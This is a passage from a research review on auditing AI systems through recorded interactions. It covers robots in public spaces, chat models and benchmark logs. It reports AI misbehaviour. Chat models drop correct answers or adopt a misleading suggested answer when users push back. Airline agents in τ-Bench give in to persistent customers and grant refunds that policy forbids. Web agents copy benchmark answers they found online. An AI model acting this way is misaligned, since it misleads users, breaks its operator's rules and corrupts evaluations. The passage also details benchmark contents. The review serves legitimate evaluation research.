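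The rules would not require a company to report the episode at the kerb. The car moved off by itself after 11 seconds, so it was not immobilised. Companies must also report hard braking, but only by vehicles on a testing permit on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which would exclude most residential streets. Since the car apparently touched nobody, there would be no crash to report.

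### Three encounters at an airport

Brown, Pelikan and Broth found similar problems with robots that move at walking pace. They spent time with the cleaning staff of a large European airport and recorded six hours of video of two robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, cleaning floors among passengers. Two of the researchers walked or stood near the robots with handheld cameras, and for one session they mounted a 360-degree camera on the larger robot.

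The team then chose 40 incidents lasting between ten seconds and three minutes. Some had gone wrong, some had gone especially smoothly, and others seemed typical or unusual. After examining these in group data sessions, they transcribed 22 shorter clips. They organised their findings around three things the robots did not take into account.

**Where other people are going**

A couple and, separately, a mother and child are walking across a hall when a robot crosses in front of them. It could probably have cleared their path before they arrived, but it stops directly in their way, and both groups stop too. After a few seconds, they start to walk round it on different sides. The robot then sets off again, into the new path of the mother and child. They have to hurry to get past, the mother pulling the child along, and the robot turns slightly towards them as they go.

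Pedestrians normally avoid each other by adjusting together, so when one steps to the side, the other can see which way to go. The mother and child took the robot's stop as permission to pass. The robot did not adjust to their new direction, and as with the car at the kerb, its next movement showed that it had not stopped to let them pass.

**Who is with whom.** Three people are queuing at an airport café when a robot turns towards the small gap between the first and second. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back, opening a path. The robot stops in front of it, wiggling slightly from side to side, while everyone in the queue stares at it. The second person moves again to widen the gap further. The robot's steering wheel spins all the way right and then left, and the robot finally goes round the far side of the queue, where the third person has to get out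 of its way.

The people in a queue may be strangers, but they are standing together for a reason, and someone walking past would normally go round them. The robot also had nowhere useful to go beyond the gap, because the counter was there. The people in the queue twice offered the robot room that it did not use, and then had to make room somewhere else.

A robot is cleaning back and forth about a metre from the doors of a busy toilet. Eight people are going in or waiting outside, some of them guarding luggage for a companion. When a woman comes out and rejoins the man waiting for her, the robot heads between the couple and their bags, and they have to snatch the bags out of its way. It eventually stops in front of the toilet door. A map of obstacles could represent the people and suitcases correctly without showing why the people are there or that the suitcases belong with them.

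The robots also depended on staff to manage the timing of their work. One was sweeping an empty gate area without difficulty until a plane arrived and its passengers came through. The robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the crowd, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away.

### What an auditor would have to add

Brown and colleagues use the robots as "breaching devices", after Garfinkel's practice of breaking everyday rules to make people notice those rules. For example, a robot that drives at a queue reveals how much people usually do to keep a queue in order. The researchers say several times that they are not evaluating the robots, because they consider it unfair to judge the machines on social interaction they weren't designed for.

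An auditor can't treat the paper as an overall assessment of the robots, because it has no criteria for failure set in advance and no estimate of how often any of these incidents happened. The team chose the clips that showed distinctive problems most clearly. The recordings also come from the daytime, whereas the cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. A typical hour of operation may therefore have been much less eventful than the clips suggest.

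The findings could still help an auditor write criteria. Airports tell passengers to keep their bags with them, so an auditor could reasonably count every time a robot comes between a passenger and a bag. Blocking a toilet door would clearly count too. The auditor could then go through all six hours of video, or preferably new recordings from several days and nights, and count how often people had to stop, change direction or move their belongings. The researchers did not want a rate, but this would provide one based on the problems they found by looking closely.

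The auditor would also have to decide how much disruption is acceptable. The robots were a success by the airport's standards. They mostly avoided collisions and caused only brief delays, and the staff found that the robots saved time. People in public places are used to small interruptions and can usually walk round a robot easily.

Brown and colleagues reply that small frustrations add up and could become serious if airports and streets had many more robots. They also point out that the cleaners had to position the robots, rescue them, maintain them and sometimes clean the same floor again. During the fieldwork, someone had to call the manufacturer because a robot malfunctioned. Six hours of video can't establish whether the robots saved more work than they created. An audit could measure this by timing the cleaners' work with and without the robots, including the time spent supervising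 them.

### Help from passers-by

Delivery robots on pavements rely on passers-by who have no connection with the company. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) walked alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, spending a week in each. They found that people consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. Instead, the robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to be let through.

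How much people noticed the robots depended on the place. In a crowded commercial district, pedestrians walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone. The robots were about knee-high, so people often avoided them at the last moment. In a quieter district, people sometimes stopped to watch. Cheon and Shin present these as partial findings, because their paper is mainly about the method of walking with robots.

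People sometimes help robots as well as stepping aside for them. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn, where passers-by helped delivery robots that had got stuck in the snow during an early phase of the service. The researchers thought the robots' cute appearance encouraged people to help. A company that recorded only whether the food arrived would count such a trip as a successful autonomous delivery, even though the robot might not have completed it without help.

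## Failures in written chats with language models

A log of a written chat with a language model contains every word exchanged, so it has none of the gaps that made the Echo's logs unreliable. But it doesn't record whether the user believed an answer, checked it elsewhere or gave up. An auditor has to infer that from the user's next message, and often there isn't one.

### Asking a model whether it is sure

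Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, used conversation analysis to examine how ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, handled repair. In one conversation, the user asked whether 9791 was a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT said it was not, because 97 times 101 is 9797, a different number. The user asked, "Are you sure?" ChatGPT apologised and said that 9791 was prime after all. When the user asked, "Are you now sure?", it returned to its first answer and repeated the irrelevant multiplication.

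Pütz and Esposito concluded that ChatGPT had followed the direction implied by each question and had no settled view of the number. Their paper uses a few conversations to illustrate a theory, so it can't show how often this happens. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, put similar follow-up questions to five models on a much larger scale. Each conversation had four turns:

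1. The user asks a maths word problem.
2. The model answers.
3. The user questions the answer, whether or not it was right.
4. The model answers again.

Of the 5,111 problems, 2,511 had a correct answer and 2,600 had none. One of the unanswerable problems involves rows of minus six crayons each. A model could respond correctly by replying that the problem has no answer. Conversation analysts would call this starting a repair, because the trouble was in the user's question.

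The researchers tried three versions of the third turn. The first, "Are you sure?", didn't identify a problem. The second repeated the model's answer and asked if it was correct. The third asked, "Shouldn't it be 36?" This suggestion was always misleading because the researchers had chosen a number that wasn't the answer to any of the problems.

| Model | Answerable problems right at first | Unanswerable problems handled correctly at first | Right answers to answerable problems kept after a follow-up | Wrong answers to unanswerable problems corrected after a follow-up |
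|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | Over 99% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% when the user suggested 36 |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97% or more | About 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | About 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |

The ranges cover the different follow-up questions. None of the models reliably started a repair, since all of them gave wrong answers to more than half of the unanswerable problems. They sometimes mentioned the difficulty while giving a wrong answer. Claude did this in about 70% of its wrong answers to these problems and Phi-4 in about 42%. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic classifier that was right only 75% of the time.

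GPT-4o, Claude and Phi-4 were almost indistinguishable on their first answers but differed clearly in how they responded to follow-up questions. GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong. Claude nearly always kept its right answers to answerable problems and reconsidered its wrong ones more often than those two models did. DeepSeek's model reconsidered far more often, which raised its average score on the unanswerable problems from 18% to 54%, but it also abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers to the answerable ones.

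Claude's tendency to reconsider also made it easy to mislead. When the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems, about 200 times as often as it did after the other two follow-ups. The suggestion hardly changed how often GPT-4o answered 36. None of the five models was good at both correcting its mistakes and resisting a wrong suggestion.

When DeepSeek apologized and gave a new answer, it was often replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. In a chat log, this looks like a successful repair, especially if the user who raised the problem then accepted the new answer.

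The study's users followed a script and never explained what was wrong, although real users often would. Lachenmaier and colleagues chose maths because it has clear right answers. They expect similar patterns in other subjects but have not tested this. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Agents that don't come back

Language models also challenge each other. Moltbook is a public forum where AI agents write the posts and comments. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared three weeks of its discussions with older discussions in five Reddit communities on similar topics. They looked for replies that challenged an earlier comment, for example by asking for a source, and checked whether the challenged commenter returned to the discussion.

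The challenged author returned in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, found a substantive repair after 47.4% of the Reddit challenges and 2.4% of the Moltbook ones. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found one after 22.2% and 1.5%, respectively. The judges disagreed considerably about how often people repair, but both found that the agents did so far less often.

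The researchers mainly searched for set phrases, such as "I meant" or "you're right". They found repairs after 2.6% of the Reddit challenges and none on Moltbook, but these figures deserve little weight. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same phrase list on conversations between models and found that its agreement with a language-model judge about repairs was barely better than chance. The search for challenges was also unreliable on Moltbook, where a judge considered only 22% of the comments found to be real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit.

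Many of the agents that seemed to ignore criticism may never have received it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the same challenges with and without showing it their text. It used typical repair phrases in about 41% of cases when it could see the challenge and about 8% when it could not. The experiment relied on the same weak phrase list, but a difference this large suggests that seeing the challenge matters. An auditor would therefore need Moltbook's records of what each agent received before treating an agent's silence as a response.

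### Failures that users don't mention

In the studies so far, someone always questioned the answer. Most of the evidence about unquestioned answers comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Users got free access to the chatbot in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, build on their own larger analysis of 100,000 WildChat conversations, which exists in more than one version. The revised version, also from 2026, found some failure in 63% of the conversations. It divided these failures into three groups:

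| Kind of failure | Share of conversations with a failure | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user overtly reacted | 12% | About 8% |
| Invisible: the user gave no overt sign | 79% | About 50% |
| Mixed: some of each | 9% | About 6% |

An auditor who read only the conversations in which users reacted would find trouble in about 13% of all conversations and miss it in another 50%.

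Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. Their larger analysis recommends that product developers use its categories to monitor failures, so the company may benefit if people accept its conclusions. They have published their code and data, which lets others check the work.

Language models did the labelling, in two stages:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately read each conversation and noted signs of quality or trouble. These include factual errors, false confidence, corrections by the user, and users giving up.
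2. Claude Opus 4.6 used these notes to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether it was visible, invisible or mixed. It then assigned any invisible or mixed failure to one or more of eight types.

The models had largely developed the list of signs themselves, with guidance from the researchers. The table below summarises the eight types. Its last column adds what a conversation analyst might find in the user's later turns.

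| Type | What happens | Possible evidence in the user's later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | Usually none, though the user may build on the mistake |
| Silent mismatch | The model gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask | Usually none |
| Drift | The replies move away from what the user wanted | The user may restate the request |
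| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same reply | Repeated requests and corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | The user may ask again or compare the two statements |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaining | None, because the user doesn't write again |
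| Partial recovery | The user or the model notices a problem, but the correction is incomplete | A correction, if the user made it |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't get what they wanted, and none of the other types explains why | Varies |

Drift was the most common type of invisible failure in the first version of the analysis. The silent mismatch was less common but more serious, with the highest share of conversations rated poor.

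### Which city had the most murders?

In one of the labelled conversations, a user asks ChatGPT which American city had the most murders by gun crime in 2019, and it answers Baltimore. When the user asks for the number, ChatGPT gives 348 homicides and says that most involved firearms. The user then asks about Chicago, and ChatGPT gives 492, again mostly involving firearms. Finally, the user asks which city had the most homicides. ChatGPT answers Chicago, without mentioning that it had named Baltimore earlier.

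The labels for this conversation include false confidence, self-contradiction and failure to do what the user asked. It is classified as both a "confidence trap" and a "contradiction unravel". The user never objects, so a search for complaints would not find this conversation.

A conversation analyst would probably focus most on the last two questions. A user who trusted the first answer would have little reason to ask about Chicago immediately after getting Baltimore's number. The last question repeats the first in slightly different words, just after the user has received two figures that don't fit the original answer. This suggests that the user had noticed the problem and was checking.

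The evidence isn't conclusive, because the last question doesn't mention guns and the user may have become curious about homicides in general. The omission also makes it less clear that ChatGPT contradicted itself. ChatGPT gave only the total number of homicides for each city, which doesn't prove that Chicago had more gun murders. The labelling model needed some information from outside the conversation to mark the first answer as wrong.

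The user's wording is therefore a reason to check the first answer, but it is not enough to establish whether that answer was wrong. The labelling model could judge whether it was wrong, but a reader can't tell from its label whether the user had been misled or had worked out the mistake.

### How far to trust the labels

In the first version of the analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 checked the labelling by re-examining about 1,000 conversations that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had marked as failures. It confirmed 93% of them and considered another 2% plausible. This is encouraging, but the two models come from the same company and could share blind spots. The check also included only conversations already marked as failures, so it doesn't measure how many failures Sonnet 4.5 missed.

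In another check, different models labelled the conversations from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same distribution of types as Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 noted fewer signs of trouble and put many more conversations in the mystery category. The distribution of types therefore depends partly on which model labels the conversations.

People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In one conversation, a teacher asks ChatGPT for directions, in 75 words, for someone leading the first meeting of a professional learning community, a group of teachers who work on their teaching together. ChatGPT writes a general plan that exceeds the limit. The labelling model treated this as a failure because the plan was too long and because ChatGPT hadn't asked about the group's grade level, subject or focus. The length breaks an explicit instruction, but whether ChatGPT should have asked for details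 is a matter of opinion, because the teacher may have wanted a general plan to adapt.

Of the failures the labelling model re-examined, it marked 79% as cases where the assistant wrote an answer when it could have asked a question. This is a serious problem if users generally wanted to be asked, but if many were happy with a rough first attempt, some of the answers counted as failures were acceptable. The log rarely shows which is true, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratings don't measure what users thought.

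The habit fits what Lachenmaier and colleagues found with unanswerable maths problems, where an outside standard left much less room for argument. When a model does not start a repair, the user has to notice the trouble first, and a user who doesn't know the subject may see no sign of it in a fluent answer.

### Newer models and newer conversations

Most of the ChatGPT replies in the larger analysis date from 2023 and 2024, so the revised version tested three newer leading models on 2,000 of the prompts. Failures were substantially less common, but the great majority were still invisible, and the types occurred in about the same proportions.

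The drop in failures is the more useful of these results. The re-run can show what kinds of mistakes newer models make, but not how many of those mistakes users would notice or complain about, because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new replies.

*A paradox of AI fluency* offers more recent evidence from real users. Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. They excluded two unusual groups from most of their results: 4,335 conversations that used a popular recipe for writing image prompts, and 1,654 that apparently came from someone using the free service to run a chatbot in a gaming group. That left 20,969 conversations.

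The two groups made up more than a fifth of the original sample. An auditor who calculated a failure rate without reading any of the conversations would not know that the rate partly reflected a prompt recipe and another person's bot.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated how fluent the user seemed to be with AI in each conversation, on four levels from minimal to high. It looked for behaviour such as refining a request over several turns, and counted passive acceptance of replies as a sign of low fluency. The differences between the lowest and highest levels were large:

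| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Visible failures as a share of all conversations | About 3% | About 38% |
| Invisible failures as a share of all conversations | About 21% | About 14% |

The last two rows are products of the figures above them. Highly fluent users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. But an auditor who counted only visible failures would conclude that they had about 13 times as many failures as the least fluent users, when they actually had fewer than three times as many. A company that relied on complaints to decide what to fix would mostly fix problems for its most skilled users.

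The link between fluency and visible failure is partly built into the ratings, because pushing back makes a failure visible and also helps make a user seem fluent. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visibility after controlling for conversation length, task difficulty and the number of fluent behaviours. These controls don't fully separate fluency from visibility, because the overall fluency rating could still reflect how the user responded to a mistake. The ratings also apply to conversations, not people, so the same person could seem fluent at work and passive when asking for a recipe.

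### What next-turn proof would pass over

Schegloff, in *Repair after Next Turn*, argued that people routinely show in their turns how they have understood each other, which lets them recognise and repair breakdowns. But they do not check their understanding after every turn. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, explain that people carry on unless they see evidence of a misunderstanding, and that conversation analysts deliberately limit themselves to the same evidence. If two people later discover that they understood their agreement differently, Albert and de Ruiter would still regard the original conversation as successful enough for the two people at the time.

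Next-turn proof is a reasonable way to study how people keep a conversation going, but an auditor using it would count a conversation as successful when someone receives a false answer, believes it and leaves. The confidence trap and the silent mismatch are failures because nothing interrupts the exchange. If the WildChat figures are even roughly right, an auditor who relied on next-turn proof alone could miss most of the failures in written chats.

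Conversation analysts reasonably reply that close reading is designed to pick up signs that aren't overt, such as when users rephrase a request, narrow it, repeat one word of it or abruptly change the subject. The final question about homicides may be one such sign.

Albert and de Ruiter describe one such practice, the embedded correction, in which a speaker corrects something without stopping to point it out. A customer in a shop talks about "wales", the salesman answers using the word "threads", and the customer switches to "threads" without either of them mentioning a mistake.

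A misunderstanding in a chat can also pass without either side pointing it out. Pütz and Esposito told ChatGPT that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". ChatGPT expressed sympathy about the violin. In one version of their next turn, they wrote that it had shattered and left them with small pieces of glass. ChatGPT switched to advice about broken glass and did not mention its mistake. A search for complaints would miss this exchange, but an analyst could tell from the word "glass" that the bottle had broken and that ChatGPT had misunderstood the first message.

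Some of the eight types depend on this kind of evidence. In a death spiral, the user repeatedly asks for something or corrects the model, which conversation analysts would treat as trouble. A partial recovery can begin with the user pointing out a problem. Some conversations of these types may be in the mixed group, but the definitions suggest that close reading could find a fair number of the failures that have no explicit complaint.

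Most conversations in the larger analysis have only one user turn, so there is no reply to read for signs of failure. In the first version of the analysis, invisible failures made up 78% of all failures, but only 54.7% of failures in conversations with more than one user turn. If both figures are right, at least half of all failures, and about two-thirds or more of the invisible ones, occurred in single-turn conversations.

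A user leaving the chat can also be a sign of failure, but it is equally consistent with success, as was Rob's silence after the Echo started his radio station. To label a departure as a walkaway, the labelling model first had to classify the answer as not meeting the user's need, so the departure itself added little evidence of failure.

The lower share of invisible failures in longer conversations is also only limited reassurance. People may continue a conversation because they have noticed something wrong, which could give longer conversations more of the visible failures. Even in these conversations, more than half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also found that harder tasks made failures less visible, after controlling for conversation length and the user's fluency. Users may be least able to check the answers to these tasks themselves.

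Recording the user as well as the chat, as Suchman did with people using a photocopier, would capture some of the evidence missing from the chat log, such as a remark to a colleague or a search in another window. It would not help much with a confidence trap, because a user who believes a false answer will behave like one who believes a true answer.

An auditor needs outside knowledge to find such cases, as Suchman did with the copier's feeder. The auditor can check a sample of answers, including ones that nobody questioned, against reliable sources and then go back to the conversations where the answer was wrong. Close reading can help explain why the user had no reason to doubt the answer. For instance, the model may have guessed what an ambiguous request meant without saying so. The sample has to include single-turn conversations, and its selection can't rely on complaints. Automated labelling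 could help find candidates in a large log, provided people also check conversations the software marked as successful.

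## What close reading found that test scores did not

For most of the systems described so far, the recordings showed trouble that the usual scores don't measure. The table below compares the cases.

| System | Trouble | Who noticed it | Who absorbed the cost | Was there a score that should have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | The help system accepted one page as the whole document | Suchman, on the tape, and the users only once they were stuck | The users | No. Every screen matched the design |
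| Echo at home | Refusals gave no clue to the cause | The whole family | The family, who kept rewording the request | Not quite. Speech recognition scores measure a different step |
| Echo at the food pantries | The device did not wake | The participants and the researchers | The participants, some of whom gave up | Perhaps a wake-word test, if its speakers included beginners |
| Pepper | It treated a laugh and a polite goodbye as something to answer | Visitors and bystanders | Visitors, and the bystanders who explained its behaviour | None reported |
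| ChatGPT's voice mode | It broke off when the user said "yes" | Probably Emma | Emma, who stopped acknowledging it | Yes. Tests of this appeared in 2025 |
| Self-driving car | Its stop looked like an offer to yield | The family at the kerb and the passenger | The family | No. Crash rates count only collisions |
| Cleaning robots | They cut through groups and blocked a door | Passengers and cleaners | Passengers and cleaners | None reported |
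| ChatGPT in writing | It gave false answers that users did not challenge | Often nobody, until a model labelled the log | Anyone who relied on the answers | Yes. Tests of factual accuracy |

In nearly every case, people present noticed that something was wrong, but the company rarely received their reactions in a form it would count as a failure. The problems also mostly affected users and bystanders, who lost time or changed how they behaved, so a company watching its own figures had little reason to investigate. The airport is a partial exception, because its own cleaners had to rescue the robots.

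Emma's case shows why the recordings shouldn't get too much credit. *An LLM Is All You Need* explains that Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests for voice systems that listen while they speak, includes a scenario, added in 2025, in which the user acknowledges what the system is saying. Rudaz recorded Emma in the same year. The test's designers could have known about the problem without the recording, since linguists had described such acknowledgements by 1970. The recording also showed that Emma gave no more of them afterwards.

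None of the recording studies also ran a benchmark on the same version of the system, so the table can't show that a system scored well and failed its users at the same time. More direct evidence comes from studies in which researchers went back to the records behind a score.

### Half the tasks in an airline test

τ-Bench is a test of customer service agents developed by the AI company Sierra. In its airline part, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a flight. The agent talks to this simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the logs of 13 models on this test, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

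They used a score called pass^5, which estimates how likely an agent is to succeed at the same task five times out of five. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks five times each:

| | Successful runs | Success rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Task B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 9 of 10 | 90% | 50% |

If there are more than five runs, pass^5 is the share of all possible groups of five that contain only successes. Ten runs give 252 possible groups of five. If nine of the ten runs succeed, 126 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^5 is 50%. The measure is strict, but a company that uses an agent to serve thousands of customers has good reason to care about consistency.

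Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation the policy prohibited. In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and one customer confused the direction of a flight. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a seat-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

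When the researchers excluded the flawed half of the tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

Part of this rise was inevitable, because the researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. The result therefore depends on whether the tasks were flawed. A team at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nearly all of the 25. The exact number is debatable, but two groups of people working separately concluded that about half the test was faulty.

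Here the logs mainly showed faults in the test, and the agents were better than their scores suggested. Logs can also show that scores are too high. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, and coding agents that could look up a later version of the code they were supposed to fix.

### Agents that gave way to persistent customers

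The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

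Pass^5 counts a wrongful refund the same as any other mistake, although an airline would want to know which to expect. Thirteen tasks are too few to rank models, and both of these models are old, so the comparison is more useful as an example of how one score can combine failures with very different consequences.

The customers in this study were language models following instructions, so it did not examine a deployed system. The reviewers judged each run against the policy and the answer key. They did not use conversation analysis, which would have examined how each party interpreted the other's turns. Some of the authors work at Transluce, which makes the software they used to read the logs, and the paper argues for wider use of log analysis. The study shows that reading the records behind a score can change what the score appears to mean, but it can't establish that conversation analysis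 in particular would do so.

### Callers who said "start over"

An older study did apply conversation analysis to the records of an evaluation. The DARPA Communicator project, run by the US military's research agency, developed telephone systems for making travel plans. Its 2001 collection contains 1,684 calls to systems from eight companies and research institutions. A survey asked callers whether they agreed that they would like to use the system regularly. In 623 of the 1,314 answers (47%), the caller disagreed, and in 390 of those the caller disagreed completely.

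The survey could show that callers were dissatisfied, but not why. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (Wallis, 2023), a version of a 2008 article, looked for causes by finding signs of anger and working backwards. Only three calls contained unmistakable swearing, possibly because callers knew that researchers were listening. Wallis then searched for "start over", which appeared in 239 calls, 13 times in one of them. Speech recognition errors were a big factor, but Wallis was more interested in calls where something else had gone wrong, and analysed two of them in detail.

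In one call, a caller wants to fly from Duluth, Minnesota, to Chicago. The system recognizes "Duluth" as "Toulouse" and asks the caller to confirm "toulouse minnesota". The caller says yes, apparently without hearing the difference. The system later says no records match and asks whether the caller would like a different date. The caller answers "no!" with sharply rising intonation, which Wallis takes as indignation.

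Conversation analysts have found that people usually hesitate and offer an explanation when they give a disappointing reply, such as a refusal. The system did neither, and its question about the date led the caller away from the real problem. Wallis suggests it could have mentioned that Toulouse flights go via London or Paris. The caller might then have noticed the mistake.

The other caller wants to fly from Atlanta to London. The system offers a United flight, and the caller asks for British Airways. The system replies that British Airways has no flights and offers United again. The caller asks about British Airways twice more while the system starts working through a list of 14 other flights. Eventually the caller says "give me the original", but the system offers the next flight on its list.

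Wallis thinks the caller set the United flight aside to find out why the system had no British Airways flights to London, then returned to it. The system treated each turn as part of the same search. It lacked what Wallis calls mixed initiative, the ability to let a caller introduce a new topic and then return to the earlier one.

Wallis's diagnosis, unlike the survey result, gives a designer something specific to build. But the survey had already detected the failure, so close reading only added a possible cause. The diagnosis also rests on two calls that Wallis chose because they had gone badly, and Wallis leaves open how many problems mixed initiative would solve.

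Wallis argues that poor speech recognition doesn't fully explain what went wrong in the Duluth call, because the caller made the same mistake as the system. This is only partly convincing, since the call would probably have gone well if the system had recognized "Duluth". The British Airways call is better evidence, because the system recognized the caller's requests correctly for most of the call and still didn't follow what the caller was doing.

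### Would a better benchmark be enough?

Benchmarks could be extended to include these troubles, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful designers can't foresee everything an agent will do, especially in long tasks. Their argument is reasonable, but it is one from principle. It can be checked more specifically for spoken turn-taking, because researchers built tests in 2025 and 2026 for the kinds of trouble that the recordings of voice systems show.

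The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests whether a system waits when the user pauses, takes its turn when the user has finished, and responds to interruptions. In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) criticise such tests for not using the definitions of these events from conversation analysis. Their benchmark consists of 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. Three annotators labelled every segment using categories based on work by Sacks, Schegloff, Jefferson and others.

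They tested 14 systems. The table shows four of them, including two turn-taking modes that OpenAI offers developers. One mode waits for silence, and the other also considers whether the words sound finished. VAP is a research model that predicts when each speaker will talk in the next few moments.

| System | Ends of turns detected | Mid-turn pauses mistaken for the end | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
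| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 seconds |
| OpenAI, silence and words | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 seconds |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 seconds |

Gemini's delay includes the time it took to produce a reply and send it over the network. The people in the recordings typically started speaking 0.15 seconds before the other person had finished, even when Jiang and colleagues left out interruptions.

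The silence-only mode also mistook nearly half of the listeners' acknowledgements and other noises for interruptions. Emma had the same problem, which the benchmark measures well. Every system the researchers tested on interruptions made this mistake more often in casual conversation than in arguments, so an average could hide how a system performs in the kind of talk it will mostly encounter.

In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) object to scoring turn-taking by fixed time limits. When a question trails off into 1.5 seconds of silence, the speaker may want an immediate answer or may still be thinking. Their benchmark, TACT, has 9,728 episodes, most of them from recorded conversations. At least three annotators judged what the speaker was doing in each episode, such as seeking an immediate answer or holding on to the turn. The score then compares the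 system's timing with people's reply timing in similar circumstances.

The best of 11 systems scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. TACT's rank correlation with human judgements was 0.81, compared with 0.46 for fixed limits. TACT is also closer than fixed limits to how a conversation analyst would treat a silence, but it assigns the speaker an intention, whereas an analyst would ask what the speaker and the listener visibly did about the silence.

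*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned τ-Bench's successor into a telephone test with 278 tasks. The simulated callers have different accents and noisy lines. They cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm" and sometimes speak to someone else. In March 2026, the voice agents tested completed 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. OpenAI's agent always responded when it needed to, but correctly ignored only 6% of the acknowledgements, coughs and remarks to other people. xAI's agent ignored 57% of them, but interrupted callers about 84 times in every 100 turns.

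These scores are already out of date. Sierra reports that the best result rose from 30% in August 2025 to the 67% that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 achieved in April 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured the same model at 52.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at 39.8%. The two Grok results may come from different test conditions.

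The same article reports on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a voice model retains instructions and stays consistent over several turns. GPT-Realtime-2 came first with an average pass rate of 48.45%. Such a test could catch a model that names Baltimore in one answer and Chicago in a later one.

*DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a result from τ²-bench, a 2025 extension of τ-Bench in which the user sometimes has to carry out steps too. Agents' success rates were 18 to 25 percentage points lower when they had to guide a user than when they acted alone. Suchman's copier also had to guide its users, and the drop suggests that this is still difficult.

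**Consistency.** Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail at easy questions in general.

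The way they chose the questions also limits what the exam can find. They began by collecting popular social media posts about models failing at simple things, and kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The categories therefore started from failures that users had noticed, and a plausible false answer that nobody questions is unlikely to go viral. Each question is also a single turn, so the exam doesn't test how a model responds when someone objects to its answer.

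### Why the new benchmarks still needed someone to read the records

The objection is right about troubles that designers already know of, but somebody still has to check that the new test measures them correctly.

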